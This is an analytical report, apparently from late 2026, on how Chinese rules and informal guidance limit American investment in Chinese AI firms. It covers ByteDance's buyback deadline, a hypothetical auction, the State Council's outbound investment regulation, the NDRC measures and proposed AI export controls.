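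In the letter, ByteDance also asks to extend its deadline to list by four years, to 11 December 2030, which implies that the current deadline is 11 December 2026. If it misses the deadline, outside shareholders gain the right to sell all their shares back to the company. That right is more valuable to a shareholder who has trouble finding another buyer, so an American fund would give up more by agreeing to the extension if its usual American buyers need Chinese government consent. It is unclear whether the shareholders have agreed, or what price ByteDance would have to pay them.

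ByteDance has good reason to want the delay. If holders of a tenth of the company demanded to be bought out at the November price, it would owe them $40 billion. In September it borrowed $29.6 billion in dollars, after banks had offered more than $30 billion (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). So ByteDance could still raise plenty of dollars without selling shares to Americans, but that loan would not have covered the buyout.

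### What excluding American bidders could cost

A hypothetical auction shows how the restriction could lower the price of ByteDance shares. An American fund wants to sell 1 million shares, and four bidders are interested. The price rises until only one bidder is left.

| Bidder | Most it would pay per share |
|---|---|
| First American fund | $290 |
| Chinese fund | $280 |
| Second American fund | $270 |
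| Gulf fund | $250 |

If everyone can bid, the Chinese fund drops out at $280 million and the first American fund wins, paying the seller about that much. Without the two American funds, the Gulf fund drops out at $250 million and the Chinese fund wins, so the seller gets about $250 million, almost 11% less. A Chinese employee selling the same shares would lose the same amount, because the restriction depends on who buys. The Chinese fund gains because it pays about $250 million for shares it would have bought at $280 million.

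The loss depends on how much the other bidders would pay. If the Gulf fund were willing to pay $285, the price would be $285 with the Americans and $280 without them, a fall of less than 2%. If the Gulf fund did not bid, excluding the Americans would leave the Chinese fund with no competition, and the seller might get little more than ByteDance's buyback price of $241.35.

Requiring approval for American purchases can have nearly the same effect as banning them. Suppose the Chinese fund offers $280 immediately and the first American fund offers $290 if the government approves. If the government refuses, the Chinese fund will have spent its money elsewhere and the seller will have to accept $250 from the Gulf fund. The American offer is therefore better only if the chance of approval is above 75%, and the seller would want an even higher chance to make up for the wait.

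Competition among bidders in Bank of China's sale raised ByteDance's implied valuation by a third. Cao and Fan do not give the losing bidders' nationalities, so readers cannot tell from their account what the price would have been without Americans. American funds might also stay out of a future auction because of their own government's rule, in which case China's restriction would not lower the price any further.

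## New Chinese controls from June to December 2026

The April instructions do not seem to have become a published rule. Between June and October 2026, China issued two sets of rules on investment abroad and proposed new controls on technology exports, and Reuters reported that officials were also discussing who may fund AI start-ups. The new rules mainly concern Chinese money and technology leaving the country, but they can still affect American investors because much American money has entered Chinese companies through holding companies outside China.

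### The State Council's outbound investment regulation

The State Council approved its Regulation on Outbound Investment on 17 April, a week before Bloomberg's report, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). Premier Li Qiang signed it on 5 May, as Xinhua reported, and it took effect on 1 July.

Work on the regulation began before the April instructions, so it is not simply a written version of them. It was on the State Council's legislative agenda in 2025, and drafting took more than a year, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, which includes an unofficial translation. Some observers think the Manus case added momentum, but the official explanation mentions no particular case.

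Under Article 2, an investor in China makes an outbound investment by directly or indirectly acquiring ownership, control, management rights or other interests in a business or assets abroad. Individual residents count as investors, which matters for start-ups because a founder usually owns the offshore holding company personally. Individuals' outbound investments previously fell mainly under foreign exchange rules, according to Chambers' *Quick review on the State Council's new outbound investment regulation*.

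Article 15 creates a national security review for outbound investments, the counterpart to China's existing review of foreign investment. It also covers later "transfers or disposals" of what the investor acquired. A sale between two foreign companies could therefore need Chinese clearance, wherever they are registered, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026). The firm also warns that officials might apply the article to deals that have already closed. The government had not published any filing thresholds, procedures or deadlines when the firm wrote.

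The Financial Express reported that Han Shen Lin, of the consultancy The Asia Group, thought the rules were largely meant to stop Chinese firms from selling strategic assets to foreigners. The April instructions reportedly had a similar aim, though "strategic assets" suggests whole businesses more than a 3% stake.

Only Article 25 deals directly with foreign money entering China. It lets the authorities restrict or ban investment in China by a foreign organisation or person that does any of the following:

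- endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests
- breaks off ordinary business with Chinese companies in violation of normal market principles
- discriminates against Chinese investors abroad and unreasonably restricts their rights

The authorities could use Article 25 against an American fund, but they would have to point to something the fund had done. The April instructions reportedly depend only on where the money comes from, so an American endowment that had never harmed a Chinese company would still need approval, though it would be unlikely to face action under Article 25.

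The article is harder to apply to a fund that abandons a Chinese deal to comply with the US outbound rule. An official could argue that the fund had broken off ordinary business. The fund could reply that it was obeying its own country's law, but the article does not make clear whether that is a defence.

### The July meetings

On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed new limits on who may fund AI start-ups in meetings. They would have had less reason to do so if a general written rule had already settled the question. The report is therefore consistent with the NDRC's denial in May and with Bloomberg's account that regulators had spoken to several companies without publishing anything.

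The July discussions are not evidence that the April instructions had lapsed. Regulators could have kept telling Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American money while they considered whether to extend the policy to smaller companies or to investors from other countries, or whether to replace private guidance with a formal rule. A company instructed in April would have been unwise to treat the discussions as permission to take American money.

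### The NDRC's outbound investment measures

The NDRC published draft measures on outbound investment on 21 August and took comments until 20 September, Reuters reported. Allen & Gledhill's *China’s NDRC seeks public comments on revised Measures* (2026) explains that the draft brings the commission's rules into line with the State Council's regulation. As departmental rules, the measures rank below that regulation.

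China issued the final version of its revised outbound investment measures on 22 October, the same day the US Treasury proposed widening its own restrictions. China had published a draft in August, so neither was a reply to the other. The final version took effect on 1 December and replaced measures from 2017, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026).

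The measures keep the existing system of approvals and filings broadly stable and extend it to individuals, according to 杭州网's *护航对外投资高质量发展，新办法12月1日起施行* (2026). Chu (2026) reported in *China's NDRC issues updated outbound investment rules* that projects need the NDRC's advance approval if they are in sensitive places, such as countries in conflict, or sensitive industries, such as weapons development. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun noted that the measures also impose duties on professional advisers, with penalties for breaches. A law firm that helps a founder set up a Cayman company may therefore ask more questions than before.

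Two of the reporting duties could affect American investors. The first concerns money that returns to China. The old rules required a report on large reinvestments by Chinese-controlled companies abroad. The August draft removed the $300 million threshold, according to the consultancy Kaizen, and also covered "round-trip" investments. If a founder controls a Cayman company that raises money from Americans and passes it to a subsidiary in Beijing, the transfer could be a round trip. The official summaries of the final version mention better reporting of reinvestment but give no threshold.

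The draft also required investors to report foreign demands for technology, data or the sale of assets if those demands threatened China's interests, according to MLex's *China plans outbound-investment reporting on foreign data, technology demands* (2026). This could conflict with the US outbound rule, which in practice makes American investors ask how a company trained its models. Caixin's *China’s Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026) reported that the NDRC was concerned with discriminatory measures by foreign countries, so a fund's routine questions probably do not need to be reported. A cautious company might still check with the NDRC before answering them.

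Press coverage could suggest that the measures are a new screening system for foreign investors. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Китай ужесточил надзор за зарубежными инвестициями* (2026), described the 2017 measures as rules on foreign investment in China, but they governed Chinese investment abroad. It also reported that the authorities can now ban foreign companies and individuals from investing in China. That appears to be the retaliation power in Article 25, which Kommersant linked to harm done to Chinese investors. In an interview published by Xinhua on 22 October, an NDRC official explained the new measures without mentioning any approval for foreign money entering China.

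### The proposed export controls on AI

On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The full proposal covered 40 technologies, including some in solar power and biomedicine, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November, with a final version to follow.

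The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian gave details that Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, summarised:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Export banned |
| Agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Export banned |
| Models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Export restricted |
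| Agents above a set level of performance | Export restricted |
| Models with over 10²⁶ training operations, over 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability | Thresholds for large models on the list |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would exceed the second size threshold regardless of how much computation went into training it. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the US outbound rule bans American investment. The US rule could therefore ban Americans from investing in a model's developer even if the model is below China's computing threshold for exports.

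Most AI technology would remain free to export. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreign customers could keep using even restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and open-source releases would get automatic licences. The controls would apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or installs it on servers abroad.

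Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, more than three weeks before the comment period ended. Leonhard Xu, of the consultancy Sinolytics, had expected the registration requirement to apply immediately, even to exports already under way, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). It is unclear whether the two companies were following an existing rule or acting on the proposal early. If they acted early, this would be another case of Chinese AI companies adjusting to what regulators want before the rules are final.

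These controls would not stop an American fund from buying shares in a Beijing company, because a shareholder does not normally receive the company's models. They could affect the fund if the deal also includes a licence, a joint venture or the transfer of patents and code to an offshore parent. Ting Peng, a partner at BZW Law Firm, expected the registration requirement to apply to some cross-border investments and corporate deals, particularly in biopharmaceuticals.

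### How outbound rules can affect an American investment

Suppose a founder in Beijing owns an AI company and wants $100 million from an American fund. The fund prefers to invest offshore, so the founder sets up a Cayman holding company. After the investment, the holding company is worth $1 billion and the fund owns 10% of it. The table leaves out the US outbound rule and the April instructions.

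| Step | Chinese rules that may apply |
|---|---|
| The founder sets up the Cayman company | The founder is making an outbound investment and may have to file it with the provincial authorities |
| The Beijing company transfers its model to the Cayman company | The transfer needs a permit if the model is on the restricted list, and is illegal if it is on the banned list |
| The Cayman company sells new shares to the fund | The outbound security review might apply |
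| The Cayman company sends the $100 million to a subsidiary in Beijing | The founder may have to report a reinvestment |
| Two years later, the founder sells some existing shares to the fund | The outbound security review might apply, and more clearly than to the first sale |

The first sale to the fund is the hardest step to classify. The company issues new shares, which reduces the founder's stake from 100% to 90%, but the founder doesn't transfer any shares. Officials could call the whole arrangement a disposal of Chinese technology, particularly if the model has also moved offshore, but that would be hard to justify if the model and the engineers stayed in Beijing. When the founder later sells existing shares, the sale clearly transfers an interest in an overseas company.

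Under all of these rules, a Singaporean fund would face the same steps as an American one. But officials could learn about a deal from the filings while they can still influence it, and an official who wanted to enforce the April instructions could delay the founder's paperwork without mentioning the fund. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Violators can be fined 0.1% to 1% of the investment, according to Morrison Foerster. If officials use the $100 million as the base, the fine would be $100,000 to $1 million, a small amount compared with the founder's remaining $900 million stake. The authorities can also order an investor to sell shares or assets and ban the investor from investing abroad for up to three years. A forced sale is the much greater risk for both the founder and the fund because it could break up the company they own.

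Almost none of these outbound rules apply if the founder keeps everything in a mainland company, because the American fund is then making an ordinary foreign investment in China and no Chinese investor has acquired anything abroad. The rules will therefore matter less to Moonshot's future funding once it finishes moving its ownership to the mainland. The move itself may still fall under them, because closing a Cayman company means disposing of overseas assets. According to Morrison Foerster, reversing an offshore restructuring can also trigger other countries' export controls.

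### Investment in the Trump–Xi talks

After Xi Jinping visited the United States, China and the United States agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI, according to China Money Network. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported that by mid-October the two governments were making progress on AI safety talks and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. Neither account mentions an agreement on investment.

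Investment may still have come up, since the two governments were reportedly negotiating over it in April. The presidential consensus that MOFCOM invoked against the Treasury's proposal in October could be a specific understanding on investment or a general promise to keep economic relations stable. In the remarks reported in ChinaTechNews' *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026), the ministry did not identify any commitment that the Treasury had broken.

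Both governments proposed new controls within weeks of the presidents' summit. Wendy Cutler, an expert on Asian trade policy, warned that Washington might retaliate for China's proposed export controls. The Treasury's proposal appeared six days after China's, but Congress had ordered new regulations the previous December, so the timing alone doesn't show that it was retaliation. No report seems to connect the summit talks with the April instructions.

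### The restriction in December 2026

By early December no Chinese agency had publicly confirmed the April instructions or announced their withdrawal. No public reports seem to exist of an American investor being granted or refused approval. This is weak evidence about how often either happens, because a company that turns a fund away has no reason to announce it, and an approval would be awkward to publicise after the NDRC's denial.

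*The Chinese State Goes Abroad* (Kam 2026) describes how Chinese officials used informal "window guidance" to restrain Chinese investment abroad in 2016, then turned this into written rules in 2017. A similar interval would put a written version of the April instructions in 2027. However, one precedent is a weak basis for a forecast, and the 2016 guidance concerned money leaving China.

Beijing also has a diplomatic reason not to publish a rule. People's Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026) quoted business leaders and market watchers who accused Washington of politicising economic ties. A published rule that singled out American investors would invite the same criticism.

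If the Treasury adopts its October proposal, China could present a ban on American investors as retaliation, citing both the Foreign Investment Law and the new outbound regulation as its legal basis. But the Treasury's ban would already keep most American money out of private Chinese AI companies, so a Chinese ban would add little.
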